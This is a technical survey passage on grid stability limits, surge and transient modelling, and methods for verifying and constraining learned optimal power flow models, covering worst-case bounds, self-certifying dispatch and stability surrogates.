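Western Power's *Power System Stability Requirements Guideline* (2021) gives damping limits for a network in Western Australia. For voltage, *Synthesizing Voltage Ride-Through Controllers for Data Centers* (Wang, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) translates two fault ride-through rules into signal temporal logic (STL). Fault ride-through means staying connected during a short voltage dip. Grid operators originally required it of generators, and these two rules extend it to data centres. ERCOT, the grid operator in Texas, is still developing one of them, and the other is in force at Energinet, the Danish operator.

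| Requirement | Threshold | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency without a contingency | 49.85–50.15 Hz; excursions to 49.75–50.25 Hz for at most 5 minutes at a time and 1% of any 30 days | Australian mainland, AEMC |
| Frequency in normal operation | 49.8–50.2 Hz, within statutory limits of 49.5–50.5 Hz | Great Britain, Monir and colleagues |
| Lowest frequency after the loss of a generator | 49.5 Hz on the mainland, 48.0 Hz in Tasmania; back to 49.85 Hz within 5 and 10 minutes | Australia, AEMC |
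| RoCoF after a credible contingency | 1 Hz/s over any 500 ms on the mainland, 3 Hz/s over any 250 ms in Tasmania | Australia, AEMC |
| Damping | Ratio of at least 0.1; any oscillation halves within 5 seconds | Western Australia, Western Power |
| Voltage recovery after a dip to no less than 0.5 per unit | Above 0.8 within 0.5 s and above 0.9 within 2 s; otherwise data centres may disconnect | Texas, draft, Wang and colleagues |
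| Fault ride-through, data centres | Stay connected during such a dip; draw at least the earlier power multiplied by the voltage; return to 90% within 2 s of recovery | Texas, draft, Wang and colleagues |
| Fault ride-through, data centres | Stay connected along a set voltage curve; no minimum power; return to 80%, 90% and 95% after 5, 20 and 30 s | Denmark, Wang and colleagues |

These numbers are specific to their grids. The western North American grid in the simulations of April 2026 and the business-as-usual policy in the nine-bus study would both fail to meet Western Power's damping limit.

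Western Power requires a damping ratio of at least 0.1 and a halving time of at most five seconds, and each criterion is stricter at different frequencies. An oscillation at F hertz with a damping ratio of 0.1 takes about 1.1/F seconds to halve, so the ratio is the stricter test above 0.22 Hz and the halving time is stricter below it. At that ratio, Iberia's inter-area mode at about 0.2 Hz would take 5.5 seconds to halve, so it would fail the halving-time test even though it meets the ratio.

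A damping limit also needs a measurement method. EPRI, the Electric Power Research Institute, estimated damping during the Iberian oscillations by fitting growing or decaying waves to selected time windows. It found a ratio close to zero and concluded that the mitigation plan was relatively ineffective, whereas ENTSO-E calls the same measures successful. Different windows could explain much of this disagreement, because damping changed while the operators were acting. If a property specifies only the ratio, both sides can claim that the evidence supports them.

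The ride-through rules require a data centre to stay connected if the voltage recovers on schedule, and allow it to disconnect otherwise. This requirement assumes a recovery schedule that whoever controls the grid's voltage, which could be a learned controller, is responsible for meeting. To turn ERCOT's text into a formula, Wang and colleagues also had to decide how to define the power before the fault and how long the power must stay at 90% to count as recovered, because the text specifies neither. Without a minimum time, a momentary spike would count as recovery.

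### Inertia and the rate of change of frequency

A steady-state check of reserves asks whether the remaining generators have enough spare capacity to replace the largest unit. It does not show how fast the frequency falls before they do so. That depends on the kinetic energy E stored in all the rotating machines. When generation falls short by ΔP, the machines make up the difference from this store, so dE/dt = −ΔP. Kinetic energy is proportional to the square of the speed, and hence of the frequency, so a small change in frequency df changes it by 2E · df/f₀. Combining the two gives the size of the initial rate:

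RoCoF = f₀ · ΔP / (2E)

If a 50 Hz grid with 100,000 MW s of stored kinetic energy loses 1,000 MW of generation, its frequency initially falls at 50 × 1,000 / 200,000 = 0.25 Hz/s. With 25,000 MW s stored, it falls at 1.0 Hz/s. Forty 500 MVA machines, each with an inertia constant of 5 seconds, store the larger amount of energy, and ten store the smaller. Both grids can hold the same 1,000 MW in reserve and pass the same reserve check.

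The two grids differ in how soon that reserve must arrive. If it ramps up evenly over T seconds and nothing else limits the drop in frequency, that drop equals half the initial RoCoF multiplied by T. To stop the fall at 49.5 Hz, the full reserve must arrive within 4 seconds on the first grid and within 1 second on the second.

The second grid is exactly at the Australian mainland's RoCoF limit. E has to be the energy that remains after the loss, so if the lost unit was a synchronous machine that held 6,000 of the 25,000 MW s, the remaining 19,000 MW s give 1.3 Hz/s. Averaging over a measuring window lowers the measured rate. With a reserve that ramps up in one second, an initial rate of 1.0 Hz/s averages only 0.75 Hz/s over the first 500 ms. The formula also gives an average for the whole grid, while the frequency near the lost generator can fall faster at first. A property should therefore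 specify the measuring window and where frequency is measured.

AEMC (2023) introduced Australia's limits on RoCoF because it expected inertia to decline. In *Amendments to the Inertia Requirements Methodology*, the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) has since proposed calculating a system-wide inertia level that meets the RoCoF and frequency requirements. An evaluator can turn such a level into a condition on a learned optimiser's choices. For a loss of 1,000 MW and a limit of 1 Hz/s, the machines that keep running must provide at least 25,000 MW s of inertia between them, even if switching some of them off would be cheaper.

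### Water, gas and cooling

Water networks have no common frequency, and the quantity to watch is usually pressure. When a valve stops the flow, a pressure wave runs back along the pipe at a speed a. Each second it brings a column of water a metres long to rest. For every square metre of the pipe's cross-section, that column has a mass of ρa, where ρ is the density, and it loses momentum of ρaΔv. The pressure rise is the force needed to remove this momentum:

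Δp = ρ · a · Δv

Stopping water that moves at 1 m/s, with a wave speed of 1,000 m/s, raises the pressure in the pipe by 1,000 kg/m³ × 1,000 m/s × 1 m/s = 1,000,000 pascals, or about 10 bar.

The full surge occurs if the valve closes within 2L/a, the time the wave takes to travel the length L of the pipe and back. For a 2 km pipe this is 4 seconds. With slower closure, the pressure rise shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the closing time, so closing over 20 seconds adds about 2 bar. Open and closed are both acceptable operating points, so both would pass a steady-state check however fast the controller moved the valve between them.

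The returning wave lowers the pressure by a similar amount. A pipe that normally runs at 6 bar would fall towards −4 bar, but the water forms vapour pockets long before that, and their collapse causes a new surge. The property therefore needs upper and lower pressure limits and a time horizon of several wave periods. The disturbances should include pump failures and the controller's own commands. Telemetry that reports once a minute could miss the whole event.

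Gas is compressible, so a pipeline stores some of it, and an imbalance between supply and demand usually changes the pressure over hours. A suitable property could require delivery pressure to stay at or above a minimum for a full day after a compressor fails. Its starting states must include the amount of stored gas, because two pipelines with the same flow can hold different amounts and run short at different times.

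In a cooling system, heat capacity is the equivalent of inertia. Once the chillers stop, a circuit with 10 tonnes of water that absorbs 1 MW of heat warms by about 1.4 °C per minute, so a 10 °C margin lasts about seven minutes. The property has to relate that time to a backup chiller's start-up time.

### RMS and electromagnetic-transient models

Power engineers choose mainly between two kinds of model. The usual kind, a phasor or RMS (root-mean-square) model, tracks slowly varying magnitudes and angles. An electromagnetic-transient (EMT) model calculates the waveforms themselves, which takes much smaller time steps. The ten-minute property above needs 120,000 steps in an RMS model with a typical step of 5 milliseconds, and 12 million in an EMT model with a typical step of 50 microseconds. *Comparative Assessment of Frequency Scans using EMT and RMS Models* (2026) gives this computational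 load as the reason EMT simulation has not spread more widely, and notes that many system operators still rely on RMS models.

The choice of model can change whether a system is judged stable. In *Limitations of RMS-based Stability Assessment of Converter-based Grids* (2026), an eigenvalue analysis of an RMS model predicted that a system with a wind turbine would be stable. An EMT simulation of the same system showed a growing voltage oscillation at about 3.4 kHz, far above the range that RMS models describe.

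RMS (phasor) models can miss slow oscillations, so an oscillation's frequency alone is not enough to decide whether an EMT model is needed. *When Can Phasor-Domain Device Models Be Trusted for Electromechanical Stability Analysis* (2026) describes a small converter-run grid that is stable in an RMS model but unstable in an EMT model. It oscillates at 33.5 radians per second (about 5.3 Hz), slow enough that one would expect the RMS model to show the instability. The converters' fast inner control loops delay their response, and this delay destabilises the slow oscillation. The usual method for ranking which parts of a model matter to an oscillation gives these loops little weight, so an engineer who used it to simplify the model would remove the cause of the instability. The example was constructed deliberately, so it does not indicate how often this happens on real grids.

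AEMO requires generators to supply both kinds of model. Its *Power Systems Model Guidelines* (2023) state that an RMS model is inadequate to fully assess a plant's effect on system strength, which is roughly the grid's ability to hold a steady voltage waveform for the converters connected to it. Under the same guidelines, AEMO sometimes accepts generic models for large loads, which may omit the protection logic that determines when a particular data centre disconnects.

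For the ten-minute frequency property, a reasonable compromise is to run every case in an RMS model and then repeat the first few seconds of the worst ones in an EMT model. The repeats should also include some cases that passed by a wide margin, because the worst cases in an RMS model are not necessarily the worst in an EMT model. A learned controller inside a converter needs EMT runs from the start.

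### Properties that are too narrow

A controller can satisfy a correctly written property and still fail in service because the property covers too little. Wang and colleagues simulated a data centre with a conventional voltage controller whose behaviour depends on a hand-set weight. At a medium weight, the controller held the internal voltage just at the trip level for the first 0.3 seconds of a half-second fault. The voltage then fell, and the facility disconnected 0.34 seconds after the fault began. This controller would have passed a test that covered only the first 0.3 seconds.

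It is just as easy to define disturbances too narrowly. In Virginia in 2024, a single line fault caused about 1,500 MW of data centres to disconnect. Their backup power supplies counted voltage dips and tripped after several in a row, so a property that specified only one dip per run would not have revealed the problem. A similar event in July 2026 reportedly involved about 3 GW. The Government of Western Australia's *PSSR Standards Review Exposure Draft of ESM Amending Rules* (2026) would require plants to ride through several disturbances in quick succession.

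The evaluator has to test the whole range of voltage dips, not only the most severe. A deeper dip makes it harder for a data centre to stay connected, because its converters must use more of their capacity to support the internal voltage. But a deeper dip also reduces the power that the Texas rule requires the data centre to draw. Meeting both requirements together can therefore be hardest during a moderate dip.

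Some limits apply to accumulated time, which ordinary STL cannot express. *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) gives the example of IEEE 1547, a standard for connecting small generators, which limits the total time above each overvoltage threshold within any minute. A check on the length of each spike would pass a series of short spikes whose total exceeds the limit. The Australian rule that allows 1% of any 30 days outside the normal band also limits accumulated time.

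A stability property can miss an entire mechanism of collapse, depending on which quantity is measured. Load shedding in Spain and Portugal responded to frequency and could not stop an overvoltage collapse, so ENTSO-E's expert panel now recommends defence plans that also account for fast voltage changes. Monir and colleagues' model holds every voltage constant, so testing a property in it could not reveal this kind of failure.

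A controller can also pass a ride-through requirement without being tested by it. The requirement applies only when the voltage stays within an agreed range, so any run with a dip outside that range satisfies the formula "if the dip is within the range, then stay connected", whatever the controller does. The evaluator should report how many runs had a dip within the range.

A property can be widened until no controller can meet it. Wang and colleagues found that no controller could fully satisfy the Texas rule with the 25 MVA converters originally specified for their simulated data centre. With 40 MVA converters, a compliant controller existed at every depth of dip that the rule covers. Retraining a learned controller would not have fixed the original design, so an evaluator who sees repeated failures should check whether the equipment can meet the property.

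## Checking a learned optimiser against steady-state limits

Every stability property starts from a set of operating points. When a learned optimiser selects those points, an evaluator should first check whether they stay within the steady-state limits for every load pattern the grid may face, including untested ones. Researchers can now compute guarantees of this for grids with several hundred buses, but many are still too loose to use.

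### Training a model to imitate a solver

In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025, since revised), Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues trained models by supervised learning to imitate an OPF solver on four test grids with 57 to 793 buses. For each grid they drew 55,000 load patterns in which every load lies between 60% and 100% of its nominal value. The loads in a pattern tend to be high or low together (correlation 0.75). They trained on 40,000 patterns, monitored training with 10,000 and kept 5,000 for the final test.

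Training minimises a loss of the form

loss = Λ₀ · mean[(ŷ − y)²] + Λ₁ · mean[max(0, c − c_max)² + max(0, c_min − c)²]

where ŷ is the model's output, y is the solver's, and c is a limited quantity such as a voltage. The Λ₁ term makes violations on the training patterns less likely. It does not exclude them, and it has no direct effect on any other pattern.

Giraud and colleagues compared two designs. A setpoint model predicts the active power and voltage of each generator, and a conventional power flow program then computes the rest of the grid's state. A voltage model predicts the voltage at every bus, and direct formulas then give the currents, line flows and generator outputs. The cost of both designs' solutions was within about 4% of the cost of those from PyPower, an open-source solver. The setpoint models were 40 to 140 times as fast as PyPower, and the voltage models, which need no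 power flow program, were 6,780 to 60,397 times as fast.

Imitation is particularly difficult for the AC problem because the same loads can have several solutions. Ajeyemi, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning to Pursue AC Optimal Power Flow Solutions with Feasibility Guarantees* that a neural network gives only one output per input. If the solver sometimes sets two neighbouring generators to 1.04 and 0.98 per unit, and sometimes the reverse, a model that minimises squared error will tend towards 1.01 for both, which may be both expensive and outside the limits.

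### Average error and worst output

A model with a low average error can still produce a dangerous output. If a model is exact on 4,999 test patterns and sets one generator 100 MW too high on the 5,000th, its mean error for that generator is only 0.02 MW. The 300-bus voltage model, for example, was trained to reduce its worst violations, but it still exceeded generator limits by an average of 0.029 per unit on the test patterns and by 3.70 per unit in the worst case. On the 100 MW base that these test grids normally use, that is 2.9 MW and 370 MW.

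The largest violation in a test set is more informative, but random load patterns rarely come near the extremes of the range. The 57-bus grid has 42 loads. If each load varied independently and uniformly, the chance that all 42 fell within the tenth of their range nearest a chosen end for each would be 10⁻⁴². If the loads are positively correlated, a pattern that combines very high and very low loads is even rarer. Such a pattern can occur on a real grid, for instance when one city loses a large industrial customer on a cold evening.

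### Maximising the violation

Verification treats the search for the worst pattern as an optimisation problem. For an upper limit c_max on some quantity c, such as the flow on one line, the worst-case violation is

ν = max over x in X of max(0, c(x) − c_max)

where x is a load pattern, X is the range of patterns to cover, and c(x) is the value that results from the model's answer. If ν is zero, no pattern in X leads to a breach of that limit.

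Finding a bad pattern gives a lower bound on ν, because the true worst case is at least as bad. That bound can justify rejecting a model, but accepting one requires an upper bound, which a proof gives.

The exact method relies on the simple structure of most of these models. Each neuron computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and passes on ReLU(z) = max(0, z). If z can range from L < 0 to U > 0, one introduces a variable b that must be 0 or 1, and requires the output ẑ to satisfy

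ẑ ≥ 0, ẑ ≥ z, ẑ ≤ U·b, ẑ ≤ z − L(1 − b)

When b = 0, the condition ẑ ≤ U·b forces the output to zero, and ẑ ≥ z allows this only if z is not positive. When b = 1, the output must equal z, so z cannot be negative. These linear conditions reproduce the ReLU exactly, so a mixed-integer solver can search the whole model for the worst case. The search is difficult because there are so many combinations of b values. Giraud and colleagues' smallest models have 225 hidden neurons, which allow up to 2²²⁵, or about 5 × 10⁶⁷, combinations.

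Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies*, measured the limits of this method on the linear DC problem. They searched for the load pattern at which the cost of the model's dispatch ŷ most exceeds the optimal cost. They proved that a single optimisation is enough, maximising c(x, ŷ) − c(x, y) over both the load x and any feasible dispatch y. For each load, the difference is largest when y is the cheapest feasible dispatch, so the optimum doesn't have to be computed in a separate, nested optimisation.

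The solver finished within about a minute on systems with 57 or 118 buses. With 300 buses, it took three hours when total load could vary by about 5%, and had not finished after six hours when load could vary by 10%. It finished none of the cases with 1,354 buses. In the 1,354-bus case with the widest load range, the worst load pattern found made the dispatch about $0.58 million too expensive, while the proven upper bound on this excess cost was $236 million, roughly 400 times as much.

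A gradient search, which repeatedly shifts the loads in the direction that raises the extra cost, is much faster. On the 1,354-bus grid, it found a load pattern with an extra cost of $571,000 in 76 seconds, whereas the exact solver reached only $360,000 in six hours from its usual starting point. But the search can get stuck below the maximum. On the 300-bus grid with 5% load variation, it stopped at $572,000, although the exact solver had proved a maximum of $651,000. At 10% and 20%, neither method found more than $597,000, even though these wider ranges include the $651,000 pattern. An evaluator who relied on the search results would have concluded that the model was safer over a wider range of loads.

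Lower bounds are also useful for models that switch lines. *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching* (Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues, 2025) trains models to choose which lines to turn off to reduce wildfire risk, a problem that takes a conventional solver more than 15 hours on a 118-bus grid. It then searches for the loads and fire risks under which the model's choice leaves the most demand unserved, assuming that operators redispatch the generators as well as possible. The search replaces the AC equations with a convex relaxation, which allows every solution the original equations allow and others besides. Redispatch therefore looks at least as effective as it really is, so the calculated loss is a lower bound on the true worst case. The method always found larger losses than random sampling did.

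### Linear bounds and branching

Researchers turned to software built for neural networks to obtain upper bounds on larger models. Nellikkath, Tanneau and colleagues (2024) did so for the DC problem in *Scalable Exact Verification of Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Optimal Power Flow*, because mixed-integer programming scaled poorly. Much of this software builds on CROWN, a bound-propagation method that encloses each ReLU between two lines. The upper line is U(z − L)/(U − L), and the lower line is αz for any α between 0 and 1. CROWN works backwards from the output and combines these lines into a single linear function of the inputs. If each input has its own fixed range, the signs of the function's coefficients show which end of each range gives the maximum, so no search is needed.

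Take the function

f = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), with x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1.

Interval arithmetic bounds each part separately. Each difference lies between −1 and 1, so each ReLU is at most 1 and f is at most 2. This bound is too high because the two differences have opposite signs and cannot both equal 1. With L = −1 and U = 1, the upper line is (z + 1)/2, which gives

f ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1

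The variables cancel, so the linear bound preserves the relationship that interval arithmetic loses. The bound is also exact, because f equals |x₁ − x₂|, which reaches 1 when one input is 1 and the other is 0.

The lower bound on f depends on the choice of α. Slopes α₁ and α₂ give a bound of −|α₁ − α₂|, so equal slopes prove the true minimum of 0, while slopes of 1 and 0 prove only that f is at least −1. A refinement called α-CROWN adjusts the slopes automatically.

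Linear bounds are not always exact. For g = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) on the same square, they give an upper bound of x₁ + ½, which reaches 1.5, although g never exceeds 1. If the limit were 1.2, the result would be "unknown", because the bound exceeds the limit but no input violates it. Branch-and-bound resolves such cases by dividing the problem into pieces. Where x₁ ≤ x₂, the first ReLU is zero and the linear bound on the other is (x₁ + x₂)/2, which is at most 1. Where x₁ ≥ x₂, a second division at x₁ + x₂ = 1 makes g either 2x₁ − 1 or x₁ − x₂, and neither exceeds 1. Three pieces are enough to prove the limit here, but in a large model the number of pieces can double with each further division.

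β-CROWN carries out this procedure for ReLUs, and GenBaB extends it to other functions, including the products and squares in the power flow equations. Later work also applies bound propagation to Lyapunov conditions.

### Certified bounds for AC optimal power flow

Giraud and colleagues used these tools both to certify and to train their models. CROWN's bounds change smoothly with the model's weights, so one can add the upper bound on each violation to the training loss. The worst-case training penalises voltages and currents first and generator outputs later. Generator output depends on products of voltages and currents. The largest error in a linear bound on a product is a quarter of the product of the two factors' ranges, so halving both ranges reduces that error by a factor of four.

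For certification, the software only checks whether a violation stays below a given threshold. The researchers found the lowest provable threshold by repeated halving, within 100 seconds for the two smaller grids and 300 seconds for the others. When a check ran out of time, they treated the threshold as unproven and tried a higher one. The result is a valid upper bound on the violation, but more computing time might lower it.

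The table shows the largest violations for the voltage models, in per unit. In each cell, the number before the arrow is for ordinary training and the number after it is for worst-case training.

| Grid | Generator power, test set | Generator power, certified | Bus voltage, test set | Bus voltage, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 0.10 → 0.30 | 68.89 → 0.73 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 3.44 → 0.13 |
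| 118 buses | 1.21 → 1.48 | 70.98 → 2.32 | 0.03 → 0.02 | 1.32 → 0.38 |
| 300 buses | 3.80 → 3.70 | 171.85 → 17.20 | 0.13 → 0.08 | 2.73 → 0.37 |
| 793 buses | 0.75 → 0.76 | 3,820 → 4.66 | 0.01 → 0.05 | 53.0 → 0.35 |

With ordinary training, the certified bounds are useless. On the 793-bus grid, the bound is 3,820 per unit, or about 382,000 MW, which is 29 times the grid's total nominal load. Giraud and colleagues attribute such values to the time limits and to linear bounds that become very loose in these models.

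Worst-case training reduced the certified generator violations by factors of about 10 to 820, but the largest generator violation on the test patterns stayed about the same on two grids and rose on the other two. The test results therefore do not support the researchers' conclusion that the models learn the feasible solutions more precisely. Training may mostly have made the models easier to bound. That is still useful, because an evaluator can only use a bound if it is tight. For the 118-bus model, for example, the true worst violation of a generator's power limit must lie between 148 and 232 MW.

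The test and certified values also differ because the certificate covers every combination of loads between 60% and 100%, while the loads in the test patterns are correlated. Some of the worst combinations may never occur on the grid. An evaluator who knows which loads move together could add those relationships to X as linear constraints, and should also run a gradient search to raise the lower bound.

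Most of the violations that remain after worst-case training are too large to accept. A voltage bound of 0.35 per unit corresponds to 140 kV on a 400 kV network. The certified line-flow violation is zero for the 57-bus grid but positive for the other three. The violations remain large partly because the training penalty averages the bounds over all components. In the 118-bus model, over 70% of the generator limits have a certified violation below 0.5% of the unit's capacity, but for one generator it is 10.8%. A penalty on the largest bound would target that generator directly.

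The setpoint models have smaller certified voltage violations at the generators, between 0 and 0.10 per unit after worst-case training. Their certified violations of generator power fell by 45% to 89%. The paper gives the smallest reduction as 55%, which does not match its table. Giraud and colleagues note that one can clamp generator setpoints to their limits. But clamping changes total production, so other generators have to make up the difference, and the flows change.

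Their method cannot certify line flows for a setpoint model, because the power flow program solves its equations by iteration, which leaves no fixed formula for propagating bounds. This limitation matters because the trained models did violate line-flow limits. On the 300-bus grid, the largest violation in the test set was 1.20 per unit with ordinary training and 1.77 with worst-case training.

A voltage model avoids this obstacle but does not guarantee power balance, because the loads implied by its predicted voltages can differ from the actual loads. After worst-case training on the 793-bus grid, the mismatch averaged 15% of the active load and 28% of the reactive load at each bus, compared with 10% and 18% after ordinary training. Across the whole system, it was 1.3% of the active load and 2.5% of the reactive load, above the 1% that the researchers consider acceptable. The certificate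 applies to the predicted voltages. If operators sent the resulting generator setpoints to the real grid, the actual voltages would differ from the predictions and could fall outside the certified range.

Lines with very low reactance make the problem worse. At a reactance of 0.0002 per unit, a voltage error of 0.01 becomes a current error of about 50 per unit.

One could also certify a narrower range of loads. For the setpoint models, this removed nearly all violations, leaving at most 5% of the original bound. For the voltage models, large certified violations persisted even in very small ranges, which Giraud and colleagues attribute to loose bounds. Their range shrinks towards a single pattern with every load at 80%, so one could check this explanation by running the model once on that pattern to get the exact violation there.

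Worst-case training added little or no time for the setpoint models. For the largest voltage model, it increased training time from about 20 to 28 hours.

### Checking each answer during operation

Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (2025), in *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch*, object that screening models by verification takes a lot of computation and is "overly pessimistic". Studies keep finding models that perform far worse in the worst case than on average, including some whose dispatch costs less than 1% more than the optimum on average but can cost over 100% more. A rule that rejected every model with a bad worst case might reject them all, even if the inputs that cause it almost never occur.

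One proposal is to check each of the optimiser's answers. One model predicts a dispatch, and another predicts prices that yield a lower bound on the cost of any dispatch. If the predicted dispatch's cost is within a chosen tolerance of that bound, the user accepts the dispatch. Otherwise a conventional solver handles that case.

The lower bound comes from linear programming duality. Ignoring line limits and minimum outputs, for any price λ and demand d, every feasible dispatch costs at least

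λd − Σ max(0, λ − cᵢ) · Pᵢ,max

where cᵢ is the unit cost of generator i and Pᵢ,max is its capacity. Suppose demand is 100 MW, generator A can supply 80 MW at $20 per MWh, and generator B can supply 100 MW at $50. One model proposes 78 MW from A and 22 MW from B, which costs $2,660 an hour. If the other model predicts a price of $45, the lower bound is 4,500 − 25 × 80 = $2,500 and the gap is 6.4%. With a tolerance of 5%, the solver takes over. It turns out that the optimum costs $2,600, so the proposal was only 2.3% too expensive. A predicted price of $49 would have given a bound of $2,580 and a gap of 3.1%, and the user could have accepted the dispatch at once. Poor price predictions therefore cost time but never let a bad dispatch through.

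On a 9,241-bus model of the European grid, this combination processed 240,000 cases up to 925 times as fast as a conventional solver on 24 processors, with a guaranteed gap of at most 1%. When the gap was limited to 0.5%, it was 64 to 82 times as fast, because the solver had to handle more of the cases. The conventional solver took only about 0.07 seconds of processor time per case, so the extra speed hardly matters for a single dispatch every five minutes, but it helps with studies of thousands of scenarios.

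The guarantee covers the cost of a linear dispatch. The formulation penalises line-limit violations rather than forbidding them, so an accepted dispatch can still overload a line. For the nonconvex AC problem, a lower bound has to come from a convex relaxation, and that bound may be well below the true optimum however good the models are.

Many of these systems also include a repair layer, which changes a prediction so that it meets certain constraints. In *Optimization Learning*, Van Hentenryck (2025) presents such layers as a way to guarantee feasible solutions. The layer that Klamkin and colleagues use changes each generator's output by the same fraction of its remaining capacity. If A and B above were set to 70 and 25 MW, the shortfall of 5 MW would be 5.9% of their combined remaining capacity of 85 MW, so A would rise to 70.6 MW and B to 29.4 MW. Supply then matches demand and both generators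 stay within their limits, but the layer does not enforce line limits.

For AC limits, an ordinary power flow calculation can check each proposed operating point before it is applied. The objection to offline verification is therefore strong wherever there is time for this check and a fallback. The evaluator must then measure how often the fallback runs and check whether the solver still converges in those cases, since inputs on which the model fails may also be hard for the solver. Offline bounds can still identify a range of loads in which the model needs no fallback.

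### Correcting setpoints with measurements

Ajeyemi and colleagues used measurements from the grid to replace part of the calculation. They simulated a 20 kV distribution feeder with 93 nodes and 84 solar inverters. Every 10 seconds, their model receives measured voltages from ten nodes and outputs a small change in each inverter's active and reactive power, rather than predicting the final solution. The model approximates an optimisation problem with a unique solution, which avoids the averaging of several solutions described earlier.

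This problem restricts how fast a voltage may approach its limit:

dV/dt ≤ β(V_max − V)

The permitted rise shrinks to zero at the limit, and a voltage above the limit has to fall. Because the model only approximates the solution, the researchers derived an upper bound on how high the voltage can go:

V_max + ε_v + 2E_v + ‖Γ_v‖ · ε_NN / β

ε_v is the measurement error, E_v is the error from linearising the power flow equations, Γ_v describes how strongly the inverters affect the voltages, and ε_NN is the model's largest error. If these values are known, lowering V_max by the same amount in training keeps the actual voltage within the original limit.

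However, the bound ε_NN has to hold over the whole training region, and the researchers assume that it exists. They measured a root-mean-square error of 0.0013 on test data. To turn the formula into a guarantee, an evaluator would have to calculate the worst-case error by verification.

In the simulation, voltages rose only briefly and slightly above the limit of 1.05 per unit. A model trained to directly imitate the solver caused significantly more overvoltage, although it had more training data. One step of the measurement-based method took 2.6 milliseconds, compared with 771 milliseconds for a full AC solution. The method also does not require load data, which utilities rarely collect everywhere.

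### What a steady-state certificate does not cover

A certificate showing zero violation of every limit in Giraud and colleagues' formulation would prove that the predicted voltages, flows and generator outputs are within limits for every load pattern in the stated range, with the grid in steady state and fully intact. It would not establish even thermal N-1 security, because the formulation contains no outages.

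It would also not restrict how far the setpoints can move from one dispatch to the next. If a generator's permitted range is 0 to 500 MW, the model could set it to 0 MW now and 500 MW five minutes later, after a small change in load, without violating any limit. Giraud and colleagues leave ramping limits to future work. A check could cover them by verifying two copies of the model together, with loads that differ by no more than the load can change in five minutes, and finding the largest possible difference between their outputs.

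Moving between two certified operating points may breach a limit even when they are close together, because voltages and frequency can overshoot while generators and controls respond. The analysis of the measurement-based method also leaves out such transients. Its convergence proof assumes that voltages respond instantly to new setpoints, and the simulation calculates only the steady state after each step. If the inverters respond slowly or measurements arrive late, the repeated corrections could cause an oscillation.

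A certificate also does not establish that the grid would stay at the operating point, because it does not cover damping or fault tolerance. It would not have revealed the negative damping in the Oregon–California example or the short clearing time of the heavily loaded single generator. To include damping or clearing time in the verification, someone must first express it as a function of the operating point, which is the purpose of stability surrogates.

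## Adding dynamic limits to a learned optimiser

Stability-constrained OPF is the ordinary OPF problem with an added limit on the system's dynamic behaviour, such as a minimum damping ratio or a lowest permitted frequency after a generator trips. The problem is slow to solve, so most recent work replaces the slow part, the simulation, with a fast learned approximation called a surrogate. Surrogates work well on several small test grids, but an optimiser tends to select operating points where its surrogate is wrong.

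### Why differential equations slow down OPF

An OPF solver works with algebraic equations, so one first has to turn motion into algebra. A common way is to divide time into steps of length h and link each step to the next, for example with the trapezoidal rule:

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + (h/2) · [f(xₙ, yₙ) + f(xₙ₊₁, yₙ₊₁)], with 0 = g(xₙ₊₁, yₙ₊₁)

Every time step needs its own copy of the rotor angles and speeds in x and the bus voltages in y. A grid with 57 buses and 7 generators has 128 such variables per time step, two for each bus and two for each generator. Covering three seconds in steps of 10 milliseconds takes 38,400 variables for a single fault, and 1.9 million for 50 faults. The solver has to find all these values together, because changing one setpoint changes every trajectory. Bellizio, Cremer and Strbac (2022) note in *Transient Stable Corrective Control Using Neural Lyapunov Learning* that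 operators would ideally solve the OPF every five minutes, but that these added constraints make doing so infeasible.

A damping limit doesn't require time steps, but the solver needs the eigenvalues of the matrix A at every operating point it tries, and again for every contingency. The lowest damping ratio also has kinks where a different oscillation becomes the least damped, and gradient-based solvers handle these badly.

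One can also solve the ordinary OPF, simulate the result and adjust the dispatch until it is stable. Murzakhanov, Venzke and colleagues (2020) object in *Neural Networks for Encoding Dynamic Security-Constrained Optimal Power Flow* that this procedure may never reach an acceptable dispatch and that the adjustments ignore cost.

### A learned boundary inside the solver

Murzakhanov and colleagues moved the slow calculations ahead of time. They labelled 45,000 operating points of a 14-bus grid as acceptable or not. An acceptable point respects the steady-state limits and has at least 3% damping, both in the intact grid and after almost any single line outage. They then trained a neural network to predict the label from each generator's power and voltage setpoints. The network has two outputs, z₁ for "acceptable" and z₂ for "not acceptable", and the optimiser must satisfy

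z₁ ≥ z₂ + ε

where ε is a safety margin. Because the network consists of ReLUs, a mixed-integer solver can include it exactly, with the same binary variables as in network verification. The power balance is still nonlinear because of line losses, so the method linearises the losses, solves, recomputes them and repeats, on average seven times.

The researchers tried 125 random sets of generator costs. Ordinary OPF gave an acceptable dispatch in 35.2% of cases. Adding N-1 limits without the damping requirement raised the average cost by 5.7% but left this share unchanged. With the learned boundary and no margin, the share rose to only 52.8%, although the neural network had classified 99% of its test points correctly. The share rose to 84% with a margin of 7 and 100% with a margin of 8.

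Almost all of the extra cost came from the stability requirement. The average cost rose from $2,565 with N-1 limits to $2,943 with the learned boundary, and the margin of 8 added another $8. The researchers chose that margin using the same 125 cases, so the 100% is not an independent test result. The network's inputs do not include the loads, so a different load pattern would need new training data.

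### How optimisation exploits surrogate error

The 99% accuracy is an average over sampled points, many of which lie far from the stability boundary and are easy to classify. Stable dispatches usually cost more, so the solver reduces cost until it reaches the predicted boundary, where a small error changes whether a dispatch is classified as stable.

Suppose a surrogate's predicted damping can be off by one percentage point either way, and the requirement is 5%. If the optimiser stops at a predicted 5%, the true damping may be as low as 4%.

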